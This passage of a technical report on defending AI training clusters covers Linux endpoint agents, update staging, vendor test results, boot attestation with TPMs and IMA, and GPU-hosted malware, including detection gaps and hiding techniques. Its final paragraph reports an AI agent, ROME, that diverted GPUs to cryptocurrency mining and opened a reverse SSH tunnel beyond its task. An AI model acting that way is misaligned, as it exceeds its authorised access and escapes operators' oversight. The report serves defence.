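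Sensors can also leak data through ordinary programming errors. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine classes of bug that the eBPF verifier doesn't catch. The researchers tested on kernel 6.8, the series that DGX OS 7 uses. Across 115 existing eBPF programs, they found 137 places where a program didn't check whether a kernel function had failed. The worst bug they found copied about 4 KB of unrelated kernel memory into user space with each filename. Developers have fixed eight of the paper's nine example bugs. The leaked data would normally reach only the sensor's own process, which already has root access, so such a leak matters most if the sensor forwards the data.

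A bug that crashes machines does not always let attackers in. CrowdStrike and an outside reviewer concluded that attackers could not exploit the bug behind the July 2024 crashes, according to the company's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

### Why defenders still want an agent

An agent's kernel access and fast updates are dangerous but useful. CrowdStrike points out that a kernel driver can block a malicious program before it runs, and that a driver that loads early can catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. The faulty file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and a customer who delays such updates by a month goes without their protection until then.

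A crash is also easier to recover from than a theft. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the crash in the example costs about $10,000. A company can't undo the theft of a model's weights, which may have cost many millions of dollars to train. It could reasonably accept several crashes a year from an agent that made such a theft much less likely. But nobody has measured how much an agent reduces the risk on a compute node, where a skilled intruder with root access may be able to disable the agent.

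The case for an agent is stronger on login nodes. Intruders with stolen passwords usually arrive there, and a crash interrupts some users without stopping the training job.

### Updating the agent safely

Staged updates need to be adjusted for a training cluster. Updating 5% of the machines first on an office network limits a bad update to 5% of the staff, but if a single job uses the whole cluster, updating 5% of its nodes puts the entire job at risk. Operators should start with idle nodes, then update all the nodes of a small, unimportant job, and update the largest job's nodes last.

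The first few nodes to receive an update, often called canaries, need the same hardware and system image as the others. They should also run realistic workloads, including starting containers and saving checkpoints, since an idle canary might never have triggered the Rocky Linux crash.

Canaries are good at catching an update that crashes machines immediately, but they can't rule out rare crashes. If eight canaries run for a week without crashing, the true rate could still be as high as about one crash per 19 node-days, at 95% confidence. On 1,024 nodes, that would mean 55 crashes a day. To rule out more than one crash a week across the cluster, operators would need about 21,500 node-days without a crash, or three weeks on every node. Some faults also take a long time to appear. Red Hat's *System crashed with message 'kernel BUG at mm/vmalloc.c:2488!'* describes another crash linked to CrowdStrike's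 module, with a log that begins almost 30 days after the machine started.

Operators can pin the agent to a version they have tested, but the pin has to cover the configuration files as well as the program. They also can't keep the same version forever, because a new kernel can disable some of an old agent's functions, as in the network isolation failure that Red Hat reported. A pinned agent may also keep a known vulnerability, such as the one in CrowdStrike's connection check, so operators need a faster way to deploy urgent security fixes.

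The safest time for an update is between jobs. If a training run lasts for months, operators can update when it has to restart anyway, for example after a GPU fails. They should save a checkpoint before any planned update and keep the previous system image ready so they can reboot the nodes without the new agent. Updating the management servers and the compute nodes on different days keeps a bad update from disabling the nodes and the tools needed to restore them at the same time.

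Operators and the security team should also agree in advance on who may switch the agent off. Goldman (2024) reported that the scale of the July 2024 outage raised fears of a major cyberattack. When a training cluster crashes, staff might have to decide whether to disable the agent before they know whether the agent or an intruder caused the crash.

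## How do Linux endpoint products compare with those for Windows?

Linux products now record many of the same events as their Windows versions. They still lack several protections that are built into Windows, and independent testers have examined them less. No published test appears to include a GPU node or a cluster scheduler.

### Interfaces that Windows supplies

Microsoft controls all of Windows and documents a standard set of interfaces for security vendors. Linux has counterparts for some of these interfaces, but they come from separate projects and depend on the kernel's configuration.

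| Windows interface | What a security product gets from it | Nearest Linux counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel callbacks | Notice of new processes, threads and drivers, and a chance to block some of them | LSM hooks and fanotify permission events |
| Event Tracing for Windows (ETW) | Events from the kernel and from applications through one system | Tracepoints and audit records, in different formats |
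| Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) | The decoded text of a script before it runs | None that covers all languages |
| Protected processes | A security service that an administrator can't simply kill or alter | No standard one; SELinux rules or the agent's own kernel code |
| Early-launch drivers | A chance to judge other drivers while Windows starts | None; module signatures show only who signed a module |

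The missing script inspection matters on a training node because most jobs are Python programs. Attackers often encode a script to disguise it. On Windows, PowerShell passes the decoded text to the security product through AMSI. A Linux sensor normally records the command line that started Python, but not the code that Python then runs. Audit hooks, available since Python 3.8, can report some of this. But a job's container usually includes its own copy of Python, so the operator would have to add a hook to every image, and a user who builds the image could remove it.

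An even more important difference is that Windows can run an endpoint agent as a protected process. To kill it, an intruder with administrator rights generally has to get code into the kernel first, often by loading a legitimate driver with a known flaw. On Linux, root can normally stop any service. Some Linux agents use kernel code to block signals sent to their own processes, but each vendor has to build that defence itself, and root may be able to unload it.

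Outflank's *EDR Internals for macOS and Linux* (2024) notes that many public articles and talks explain the Windows interfaces, but few cover the Linux equivalents. A project to bring eBPF to Windows, mentioned in *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, may make the two systems more alike.

### The cost of many kernels

Suppose a vendor supports six Linux distributions, three releases of each, on two types of processor. That makes 36 combinations, and if each gets a new kernel every month, the vendor has 432 kernels a year to test. One eBPF program can run on many of these kernels, so the vendor avoids most of the separate builds but still has to test each kernel. Microsoft, for example, warns customers against using Defender's eBPF mode with one kernel version.

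Vendors may also have to maintain a second way of collecting events for machines where the first one fails. Red Canary documents a Linux sensor that switches to the audit subsystem if eBPF doesn't start, unless an administrator has set it to shut down instead. Red Canary's *Process Telemetry Data Sources* explains that one audit event can span several records, which software then has to join, and that the records lack file hashes. The same product could therefore produce better telemetry on some of a cluster's nodes than on others.

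### Defender on both systems

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint is a convenient comparison because one company makes both the Linux and Windows versions. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm, judged in September 2025 that the Linux features were on par with those for Windows Server. However, the firm compared feature lists, and the default settings differ.

On a Windows 11 laptop, Defender's antivirus component scans files as programs open them and blocks malware, unless another antivirus product has taken over. On Linux, Defender runs in passive mode by default, according to Appel, who writes about Microsoft's security products. In this mode it still collects events for EDR but doesn't block files in real time. Many operators of training clusters would choose detection without prevention anyway.

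Appel warns that switching on blocking sometimes raises CPU use, and describes a slow Linux server running Filebeat, a program that reads and forwards log files. Filebeat accounted for 67.7 of the 74.1 seconds that Defender had spent scanning, spread over 5,454 files. That is about 12 ms per file, or 12 times the delay assumed in the earlier example of data loaders opening small files. Log files are probably a bad case, because they keep changing and the scanner can't reuse its earlier results, but compute nodes often run a log forwarder too.

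### Telemetry scores

The EDR Telemetry Project, a volunteer effort that now also sells services, compares which types of events endpoint products record. A product gets one point for recording a type of event, half a point for partial coverage or for relying on the system's own event logs, and nothing if the vendor hasn't replied. The project then weights each event type by importance.

The project scores Windows and Linux products in separate tables. A product's Windows and Linux totals aren't directly comparable because the tables cover different events. For instance, the Windows table includes changes to the registry, which Linux doesn't have. In April 2025, the security company Uptycs reported the leading Linux score, 15.60.

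Scores have risen since then, with Uptycs reaching 17.30 on Linux by December 2025. In May 2026, Aegrah (2026), in *[Update] EDR Telemetry for Linux*, asked the project to credit Elastic's product with four more types of event. Two of them come from ptrace, the system call that debuggers use to control other programs. Elastic's sensor records which ptrace operation a program requested, so an analyst can distinguish reading another process's memory from changing it. On a training node, an intruder could use ptrace to take credentials from a running job's memory. The intruder could also read that memory through a special file under /proc, which a sensor would have to monitor separately.

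A product can score highly without collecting all this data by default. The project gives full marks for events that an administrator has to switch on, and Uptycs lists accessing and tampering with other processes among these. Trend Micro leaves file deletion events off unless the customer contacts support, and records file opens only in its "hypersensitive mode". These defaults make sense on a busy server, but a cluster operator who keeps them will have less evidence after an intrusion.

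A low score can be equally misleading. Cortex XDR had no Linux entry in January 2026, when blb142857 proposed one in *Initial Coverage for Cortex XDR Agent on Linux*. The maintainer did not accept documentation alone and asked for screenshots or sample data. That rule is sensible, but it means a product may lack an entry only because nobody has submitted the required evidence.

Magonia's 2026 critique, *EDR Telemetry Project*, raises the more basic objection that the project counts an event if it exists somewhere in the vendor's system, even if customers can't write detection rules that use it. Magonia says one highly ranked product limits analysts to five usable events. The project's GitHub page states that the scores measure telemetry, not detection, but Magonia found no such warning on the main website, which encouraged visitors to base purchases on the scores.

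### Linux in the MITRE evaluations

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, tests endpoint products by simulating attacks modelled on real groups. In its detection tests, the attack runs without being blocked, and MITRE grades what each product reports at every small step. The grades range from no report, through raw telemetry, to an alert that explains the attacker's purpose and method. In its protection tests, products may block the attack.

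*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed the four rounds of MITRE's evaluation up to 2022. Linux machines first appeared in the 2020 round, and eight of the 30 products in the 2022 round still had no Linux sensor. Only one of the 2022 round's nine protection tests was on Linux, and it had the lowest success rate, with nine of 17 products blocking the attack. On Windows, 21 of 22 products blocked each of two similar attacks, in which the attacker placed a program on the machine and used it to contact an outside server. The difference is large, but it is based on a single Linux attack from more than four years ago.

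The next rounds had more Linux but are harder to interpret. MITRE (2024) described the ransomware part of its 2024 round as "Windows (featuring Linux)". One of its attacks involved a Linux server among Windows machines, according to ESET (2024). Trend Micro's *MITRE ATT&CK 2024 Results for Enterprise Security* reports that the company's product raised alerts for all the Linux and macOS sub-steps. MSSP Alert's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals Pit Vendors Against Ransomware, North Korea* notes that the whole round had only 80 sub-steps, so the Linux part can't have been very large.

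Vendors' summaries of these tests also need checking. After the 2020 round, CrowdStrike claimed to have detected all 20 steps. Shen and colleagues counted 174 sub-steps and found that the product missed 22 and recorded another 88 without raising an alarm.

MITRE's *Infrastructure for ATT&CK Evaluations* lists every machine used in the 2025 round. Linux ran on five of the 14 machines in the detection tests and three of the 12 in the protection tests. All eight were Ubuntu 24.04 virtual machines that provided office services such as single sign-on, remote access, device management and a GitLab code repository. None was a GPU node or ran a scheduler.

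Sophos' *Game of clones* describes an attacker who used stolen credentials to search GitLab for secrets, copied data from it into cloud storage, and then moved the data to an outside account. This is fairly similar to the theft of training code. But Sophos' alert for the final transfer fired because someone was retrieving many objects from cloud storage in quick succession, so it probably didn't depend much on a Linux sensor. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that several vendors entered combinations of products. Trend Micro, for example, used endpoint, network and cloud modules together. These vendors' results don't show how well their endpoint agents would do alone.

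Forrester also reports that three of the 11 products blocked something in a protection test made up entirely of harmless activity. On a compute node, a mistake like that could stop a training job. Many of the products also had a blind spot for unmanaged machines, which have no agent. A cluster with agents only on its login nodes would have hundreds of such machines.

Only 11 vendors took part in MITRE's 2025 round, compared with 19 the year before. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks were among those absent, so the most recent results for Defender in this series are from 2024. Field Effect (2026) announced in May that it would join the 2026 round. MITRE published the results of the last two rounds on 11 December 2024 and 10 December 2025, so new results may come soon.

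Neither round is much of a guide to running an agent on a cluster. MITRE's *Configuration Overview* for 2024 includes a script that fixes the Linux kernel at one version and disables updates. This keeps the test fair but excludes kernel changes, which can leave an agent only partly working. In *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals*, Chelmo (2026) complains that vendors tune their products for the test and that many have been accused of using settings too demanding for real machines. Chelmo, who works for Exabeam, a seller of software that analyses data from EDR products, wants MITRE to measure the effect on performance as well.

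### Laboratory tests

AV-Comparatives, an independent testing laboratory, also runs products through multi-step attacks, but it grades them by attack step and not by operating system, so its results can't show whether the Linux versions are weaker. AV-Comparatives (2025) credited CrowdStrike's product with full telemetry at 11 of 12 steps and an active response at 10. The product also handled five tests of routine activity correctly. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Test 2026* (2026) covers a 14-stage attack run against Bitdefender's product in March 2026 with blocking switched off, which is a realistic setting for a training node.

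### How much of the gap matters on a compute node

Some advantages of Windows products are irrelevant to a training cluster. Compute nodes don't open Office documents or have a registry. An early-launch driver would add little on a node where the operator chooses every kernel module in the system image. The lack of a protected process does matter, because a defender most needs the agent to keep running when an intruder has root.

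The most worrying results for weight theft aren't specific to Linux. In the 2020 round, products recorded 43.7% of the steps in which the attacker sent data out over an existing control channel, and raised an alarm for 22.6% of those, or about one in ten of all such steps. In 2022, only one of 30 products recorded the attacker packing files into an archive. An intruder stealing a checkpoint would take much the same steps. Products have improved overall since 2020, but an alert on these steps would be harder to justify on a cluster, where users copy and compress large files every day.

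Job schedulers add a difficulty that these tests don't cover. Detection products rely heavily on records of which process started which. When someone submits a job through Slurm, the command runs on the login node, but a Slurm service starts the program on each compute node. An agent on the compute node therefore records Slurm as the parent process, with no direct link to the login that submitted the job, even if that login was suspicious. Connecting the two requires the job number or some other shared record. Shen and colleagues found no evidence in the 2022 round that products used information from one machine to protect another.

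A useful test would start with a stolen password on a login node. The tester would submit a job that reads another user's checkpoint, attaches a debugger to a running training process and then tries to stop the agent as root. The tester would also run legitimate jobs alongside it to count false alarms and measure any change in step time.

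## How can a node be checked when its system image is reloaded at every boot?

Many clusters load a fresh copy of the operating system onto each compute node whenever it starts. These nodes are stateless, meaning they keep no local changes, so a reboot removes anything an intruder has added to the system files, along with any evidence the security agent hasn't yet sent elsewhere.

Operators can check the image before any node loads it, the boot process as it happens, and files as programs load them. Each check misses some changes that another would catch, and none works well on code that users supply.

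### A stateless boot, step by step

Warewulf is open-source software that installs and starts the operating system on cluster nodes. By default, according to Warewulf's *Bootloaders* and Warewulf's *Node Provisioning*, a node starts roughly as follows:

1. The node's firmware gets an address from the network and downloads iPXE, a small boot program.
2. iPXE fetches a script that Warewulf has generated for that node. It then downloads the kernel, the system image and the overlays, which are extra files such as the node's own network settings.
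3. The kernel starts, with the entire image in memory as its root file system.
4. Warewulf's setup program adjusts some files, starts a small client in the background and hands over to the image's normal startup process.
5. That process starts the services in the image, including any security agent and the scheduler's client. The scheduler can then send the node a job, often in a container.

If a node's firmware can't load a large image directly, Warewulf can start a small temporary system that copies the full image into tmpfs, a file system held in memory. Other clusters keep the root file system on a server. *Securing Network-Booting Linux Systems at the Example of bwLehrpool and bwForCluster NEMO* (Moser, 2024) describes a research cluster in Freiburg whose nodes mount their root file system read-only over the network.

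Each boot step relies on the one before it. Moser explains that an attacker who can alter the network traffic could direct a node to a false boot server, replace the kernel or swap individual blocks of the file system. Secure Boot rejects an unsigned kernel, but it doesn't check the iPXE script, so the attacker could still change the kernel's settings. Operators can prevent this by combining the kernel, its settings and the initial file system in one signed file, but they then have to sign a new file after every change, and it's harder to give nodes different settings.

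Warewulf supports Secure Boot only with the GRUB bootloader, and its *Feature Status* still lists both Secure Boot and GRUB support as previews. Secure Boot's signatures cover the bootloader and the kernel, but not the rest of the system image, which includes the security agent.

### An agent that starts from nothing

An agent installed on a running stateless node disappears at the next reboot, so it has to be part of the image. If the agent updates itself, it reverts to the old version when the node restarts. After a restart of the whole cluster, a thousand agents might download the same update at once. Operators can avoid this by rebuilding the image for each new version.

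Giving each node a unique and lasting identity is harder. An agent typically creates an identifier when it first runs, and the vendor's console uses that identifier to tell machines apart. If an administrator runs the agent while building the image, every node may start with the same identifier and appear in the console as one machine. If the image contains no identifier, the agent may create a new one at each boot. A cluster of 1,000 nodes that rebooted daily would then have 30,000 entries after 30 days, 29,000 of them obsolete, and staff could easily overlook a node whose agent had really stopped.

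The agent therefore needs an identifier that stays the same after a reboot. It could derive one from the node's serial number, or Warewulf could supply a saved one in the node's overlay, if the product allows it. But an intruder can copy a serial number or a file. A trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that holds private keys, gives stronger proof of the node's identity because another machine can't copy its keys.

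Even with a TPM, the operator has to record which chip belongs to which node. Keylime is an open-source system that uses TPMs to check machines remotely. According to Keylime's *Attestation Security*, its agent registers under a random identifier or one that the user supplies, and by default the system doesn't verify which physical node the agent is running on. The operator can link the identifier to the node with a manufacturer's certificate that contains the serial number, or with an inventory of each node's TPM key.

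Agents usually also need a secret token to enrol with the vendor's service. A token in the image may not stay secret. Warewulf's *Security* warns that, by default, a user on a node can generally fake a provisioning request and download the image and overlays. That user could then register imaginary machines or see which directories the agent ignores. Warewulf's preferred remedy is a separate virtual network for provisioning that nodes can't reach once they are running. Warewulf can also require an asset tag, a string in the firmware that only root can read. The Freiburg cluster stored a decryption key in such a tag, although Moser points out that asset tags weren't designed for secure storage.

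A reboot erases local logs, quarantined files and unsent telemetry. An agent that sends its records once a minute could lose up to a minute's worth in a crash, and an intruder with root can reboot the node deliberately. At Freiburg, even data on the local disk becomes unreadable after a reboot, because the encryption key exists only in memory. Moser mentions a proposal to send that key to a server so investigators could read the disk later. Without such a system, staff who suspect an intrusion should isolate the node and copy its memory before anyone restarts it.

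Containers cause the same problem within a job. The container software often deletes a container's temporary files when the container exits, perhaps before an analyst has opened the alert. If the host's agent records the job number and the container image's hash with each event, the analyst can at least find out which image ran. Putting a separate agent in every container would create duplicate machine records even faster than rebooting does.

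### Checking the master image

Since all the nodes load copies of the same image, operators can check one copy instead of each node, without interrupting training jobs. They can compare its files with the software suppliers' published hashes, look for malware and known vulnerabilities, and record a hash of the finished image.

The scan covers the image only as it was at that moment, so it misses later changes on the image server, overlays that Warewulf generates afterward, and anything that happens on a running node. Users' containers need their own checks because they usually come from other sources.

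### Measured boot and remote attestation

Measured boot records which software a node loaded. Before each program in the boot chain starts the next one, it calculates a hash of that program and sends it to the TPM. The TPM combines this measurement, *m*, with the value already in one of its registers:

new value = *H*(old value ‖ *m*)

Here *H* is a hash function and ‖ means joining the two values. Software can add measurements to these registers but can't otherwise change them until the node restarts. An intruder who boots a modified kernel therefore can't restore the expected value afterward.

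Remote attestation lets another machine check the result. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes how Keylime does this. A server called the verifier sends the node a random number and requests the values of certain TPM registers. The TPM signs those values together with the number, so an intruder can't reuse an old answer. Keylime's agent on the node returns the signed values with a log of the measurements. The verifier recalculates the register values from the log, checks that they match the signed ones, and compares the individual measurements with an approved list.

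Checking a node's boot hashes against an approved list can catch some attacks that Secure Boot misses. Keylime's documentation gives the example of an attacker who installs an old bootloader with a known flaw. Secure Boot accepts the bootloader because its signature is still valid, but the hash check fails if the bootloader's hash isn't on the approved list.

Network booting can leave a gap, because the TPM receives only the measurements that the boot software sends. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes Bolted, a system that attests stateless bare-metal servers with Keylime. Bolted needed a modified iPXE that measured the boot system it downloaded. Operators can test their own cluster by changing one file in a test image and checking that attestation fails. If attestation still passes, most of the operating system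 may not be measured.

Routine updates can also make healthy nodes fail the check. *TPMSpy* (2026) found that version 251 of systemd-boot, a Linux bootloader, moved one of its measurements from register 8 to register 12. A verifier that still expected the old values would reject every node running the new image. A similar problem affects keys that the TPM releases only when the registers hold certain values. Moser notes that a kernel update can make such a key inaccessible until someone sets it up again.

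Attestation results can also help an investigation after a node has rebooted. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes storing the evidence so that auditors can check a node's past state. But measured boot covers only startup, so a node can still pass attestation after an intruder has changed its files.

### Measuring files as programs load them

The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) extends measurement to a running node by hashing files when programs run or read them, according to a policy the administrator chooses. IMA adds each hash to a log and to a TPM register, and Keylime compares the log with a list of approved files. According to Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, Keylime marks the node as failed if a file has changed or isn't on the list.

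IMA can also stop unapproved files from running. In an example from Red Hat's *Enhancing security with the kernel integrity subsystem*, an administrator copies a standard network program to a temporary directory. The copy loses its signature, so the kernel refuses to run it. If the tool used to build a system image drops these signatures, nodes that load the image could barely start.

IMA doesn't detect an intruder who changes a program only in memory. It also depends on an uncompromised kernel, as *PDRIMA* (2025) points out, so an intruder who controls the kernel can stop IMA from recording a file. MITRE's draft *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) treats the state of the running kernel separately from that of the image. Checks from a DPU would not rely on the host's kernel to report on itself.

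Exclusions leave further gaps. Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, warned Linux developers in February 2025 that the IMA log may not show everything that has run. One reason is that Keylime can ignore chosen paths and IMA can ignore entire file systems. On ordinary servers, tmpfs usually holds temporary files, and a policy written for them may exclude it. On a stateless node, tmpfs can hold the whole operating system, so the same policy could leave most of the operating system unmeasured.

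Container drift rules do a similar job without a TPM. A sensor such as Falco can alert when a container runs a program that wasn't in its original image. This works well for a web server, whose programs shouldn't change while it runs. It works less well on a compute node, where users often load programs from shared storage, which isn't part of the image. A rule that checks only newly started programs would also miss a changed library.

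### One changed library, five places

An attacker could modify the library that GPUs use to communicate so that it also copies model weights to a hidden file. Whether a check detects the change depends on where the attacker makes it. In the table, a check that "fails" has detected the change.

| Where the attacker changes the library | Check of the master image | Measured boot | IMA with an approved list |
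|---|---|---|---|
| In the master image, before the operator records its hashes | Fails if the operator compares it with the supplier's hash | Passes | Passes |
| On the image server, after the operator records the hashes | Passes unless the operator repeats the check | Fails if the boot software measures the whole image | Fails when a program loads the library |
| In the files of a running node | Passes | Passes | Fails when a program next loads the library |
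| In the memory of a running program | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| In a user's own Python environment | Passes | Passes | Fails, but so would the original library |

The first and third rows have opposite results. If the attacker changes the master image early enough, the operator unknowingly puts the malicious library on the approved list. Every node then passes attestation, and only a comparison with the supplier's version can reveal the problem. If the attacker has also compromised the supplier, that comparison passes too. If the attacker instead changes the library on one running node, the master image is still clean, and only IMA detects the change.

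### Code that users bring

An approved list works best when an administrator installs all the software, which is rare on a research cluster. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues note in their NIST guide that users regularly modify and recompile their programs and often share them between teams. One data-mining package they mention has 150 software dependencies.

If a user installs a package with 200 new compiled libraries and starts a job on 1,000 nodes, IMA could log 200,000 entries for files that aren't on the list. Keylime would mark all 1,000 nodes as failed, and an automatic response could stop the job. Updating the list before each job wouldn't fully solve this, because some AI frameworks compile new code while the job runs.

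IMA can miss changes to Python source code. Its policies commonly cover programs, libraries and files that root reads, but Python reads a training script as ordinary text under the user's account. An attacker could add a few lines to the script to copy the weights, and the log would not record the edit. PDRIMA mentions an extension by Eckel and colleagues that measures such text files, but on a cluster the extension would also record every legitimate edit.

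Operators could exclude users' directories from the check, but as with file scanning, an intruder could then hide programs there. Requiring every job to run from an approved, read-only container would be stricter, but researchers who change their code several times a day might find it intolerable.

A reasonable compromise is to use a strict list for system directories and anything that runs as root, but only record the hashes of users' compiled code. The operator can then compare those hashes across a job's nodes and investigate any node that loaded a different version of a library.

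### What the checks cost

The most relevant measurements come from Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues, who tested Bolted on servers without GPUs. Attestation added about 25% to the time it took to prepare a server. With fast open-source firmware, preparation including attestation still took under four minutes.

In a test that compiled the Linux kernel, which involves running many programs and reading many files, IMA caused no noticeable slowdown, even with a policy that measured nearly all of this activity. When an unapproved script ran, Keylime detected it in under a second, and the other servers had cut off the affected one after about three seconds.

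The servers in the IMA test had no TPMs, so the researchers emulated the chip and its delays. They also ran parallel programs on 16 servers, but that experiment measured the overhead of encryption rather than IMA. No one has yet published a figure for how much IMA slows a synchronized job.

Their method of isolating a server, which was to revoke the keys for encrypted network traffic, would also be hard to copy on a training cluster. The encryption made one communication-heavy program take about three times as long. Few operators would accept such a slowdown on the network between GPUs, so most would need another way to isolate a node.

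Repeated checks are fairly quick. *TPM-Attest* (2026), which proposes attestation to catch cheating in computer games, timed it on a desktop with about 8,000 entries in the IMA log. The first check took 15 seconds, most of it spent processing the log. With earlier entries cached, processing the log took 0.18 seconds, which brings the total to about 3 seconds. Most of the remaining time was spent waiting for the TPM's signature, which probably uses little of the CPU.

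Measuring files can slow booting because the kernel loads many of them in quick succession and sends a measurement to the TPM for each. *Quantitative Analysis of Measurement Overhead for Integrity Verification*, an older study, cut boot time from 122 to 23 seconds by sending the measurements in batches and measuring only selected files.

An IMA policy that includes checkpoints could cause long delays during training, because IMA has to hash a whole file before a program can read it. At an assumed 2 GB per second, hashing a 204 GB checkpoint would take 102 seconds. Operators should therefore limit IMA to programs, libraries and important configuration files.

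### What a reboot leaves behind

Rebooting a stateless node gives it clean system files only if the image server is clean. If an attacker has changed the image, the reboot reinstalls the malicious software, and restarting the whole cluster spreads it to every node. The approved hashes should therefore be stored on a different server with different administrators. Otherwise an attacker who controls the image server can change both the image and the hashes.

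Changes to shared storage also survive a reboot. An intruder can alter a user's login script or Python environment there, and the node will run the malicious code again in that user's next job. Stolen passwords and access keys also keep working.

Firmware is the hardest part to check. The management controller, network cards and some GPUs have their own permanent memory, which the main processor may be unable to inspect. In 2019, Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues could not attest this firmware because no standard method existed. According to Keylime's documentation, hardware authentication is expected to become more common as manufacturers adopt SPDM, a newer standard. A DPU's operating system may also keep running while the host restarts.

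For these reasons, Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues recommend doing more than rebooting nodes between jobs. Their examples of node sanitization include resetting the GPUs to clear leftover data, validating firmware, checking that critical files haven't changed, and running a health check. They suggest removing or rebooting a node that fails this check. If staff suspect an intrusion, removing the node is better, because a reboot would destroy the evidence.

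Sanitization takes time away from computing. If a reboot takes four minutes, restarting 1,024 nodes with eight GPUs each takes about 546 GPU-hours. That is negligible after a month of training, but nodes that reboot after every 20-minute job spend a sixth of their time rebooting. Operators with many short jobs could reset the GPUs after each one and reboot only when a different user or project takes over the node. When a job runs for months, operators may be unable to sanitize its nodes until it ends.

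## Can malicious code running on the GPU be detected?

A security agent on the host can only partly detect malicious code running on the GPU. It can record which program is using a GPU and which account started it, but usually not what the GPU is calculating. In almost every known case, however, the malicious GPU code also depended on a program running on the CPU, which the agent has a chance of catching.

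### How work reaches the GPU

A PyTorch program multiplies two matrices on an NVIDIA GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface. CUDA passes the request to the GPU driver, which consists of a kernel module and a closed-source library. NVIDIA published the kernel module's source code in 2022. The library runs inside the program's own process and handles most requests.

Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, traced these requests on a server with an NVIDIA A40:

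1. The library translates the request into GPU commands and writes them to a buffer in the host's memory.
2. It adds an entry to a queue, giving the location and length of the commands.
3. It writes to the GPU's "doorbell", a register that notifies the GPU of new work.
4. The GPU fetches the commands and carries them out.

The program first makes system calls to open the GPU's device file and have the kernel driver map the doorbell into the program's memory. After that, it can submit work without entering the kernel. *GPU Runtime Security*, an article by the security company Edera, describes one opaque system call per launch, but the traces suggest that a sensor often gets even less.

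One submission can also contain many operations. A CUDA graph stores a sequence of GPU operations that a program can launch together, which suits training because each step repeats much the same sequence. With CUDA 13.0, Yan and colleagues launched a graph of 2,000 operations with one doorbell write and 5.9 microseconds of CPU time. CUDA 11.8 needed several writes and 209 microseconds. Even a sensor that counted every doorbell write would therefore reveal little about the work being submitted.

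The researchers read the commands by modifying the kernel driver to pause the program at each doorbell write and copy what was in the queue. Complete monitoring is therefore possible, but they built this tool to study performance and didn't report how much it slowed programs. The tool also needed a patched Linux kernel, and many of the commands in a CUDA graph have no public documentation.

### Hiding code or data on the GPU

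"GPU malware" can mean malware on the host that uses the GPU to hide its code or data, ordinary GPU work run without permission, such as cryptocurrency mining, or an attacker's changes to the GPU's firmware or driver.

Research on using GPUs to hide malware goes back to at least 2010, when Vasiliadis, Polychronakis and Ioannidis built two prototypes for *GPU-Assisted Malware*. In the simpler one, the GPU decrypted the malware's code and the CPU ran it. In the other, the GPU decrypted one function at a time and kept the keys in its own memory, where the CPU couldn't read them. Neither needed administrator rights, but both needed a process on the host because CUDA can't start GPU work without one. The decrypted code was also in host memory while it ran.

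Later demonstrations used the GPU to spy on the host. A keylogger from 2013 read keystrokes from host memory through the GPU, so the keyboard buffer didn't appear in the malicious process's list of memory pages, although the process itself could still be found. *A step in a new direction* (Bowen, Case and colleagues, 2024) reports that JellyFish, a public demonstration from 2015, could also read host memory through the GPU. *Digital Forensics and Security Vulnerabilities in GPU*, a dissertation, reverse-engineered two more programs, Win Jelly and the Demon keylogger, that hid on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs.

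*The Impact of GPU-Assisted Malware on Memory Forensics* shows that a GPU program can keep running after the process that launched it is killed. In 2015, Balzarotti, Di Pietro and Villani started an endless program on an Intel GPU built into the processor, then killed its host process. The program continued to change a number in another process's memory. They first had to switch off a watchdog that stops long-running GPU work, which required root access. In a further test, they used a malicious kernel module to delete the driver's record of the program.

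The table shows which questions an investigator could still answer from a copy of the host's memory.

| Technique | Access the attacker needs | Which process is using the GPU? | What code is the GPU running? | Which memory can the code reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU malware | Normal user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switching off the watchdog | Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Killing the host process | Root | No | Yes | Yes |
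| Altering the GPU's memory map | Root and knowledge of the driver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deleting the driver's record | Root and knowledge of the driver | No | No | No |

Only the last technique hid the GPU code from host memory completely, and it requires loading a kernel module, which a security agent can record. The Intel GPU in the experiment shared its memory with the CPU. Balzarotti and colleagues expected a card with its own memory to leave less evidence on the host, which would make a training node harder to investigate. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on a current NVIDIA data-centre GPU.

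Criminals have shown some interest in these methods. In 2021, a post on a hacker forum offered a technique for storing malicious code in GPU memory, out of reach of antivirus scans. As of 2024, Bowen and colleagues knew of no malware that had hidden there in a real attack.

Zscaler's *CoffeeLoader*, from March 2025, describes a real case of GPU decryption in Windows malware that dates from around September 2024 and downloads other malicious programs. The malware's outer layer decrypts code on the GPU, probably to frustrate analysis in virtual machines, and then returns the result to the CPU, much as the simpler prototype from 2010 did. The malware still runs on the host, where it leaves files, contacts a control server and, in some versions, creates a scheduled task. There seems to be no public report of similar malware on a Linux training node.

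### Mining and other unauthorised work

A cryptocurrency miner uses the GPU the same way any other program does. It doesn't need to exploit a flaw, and none of its GPU commands is malicious in itself.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a recent case in which ROME, an AI agent at Alibaba, diverted GPU capacity to cryptocurrency mining. It also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, which lets an outside machine connect back in. Neither action was authorised as part of its task. A host sensor might not have recognised the mining, but it could have recorded the tunnel, just as one of Wilson's probes recorded a tunnel on a supercomputer.

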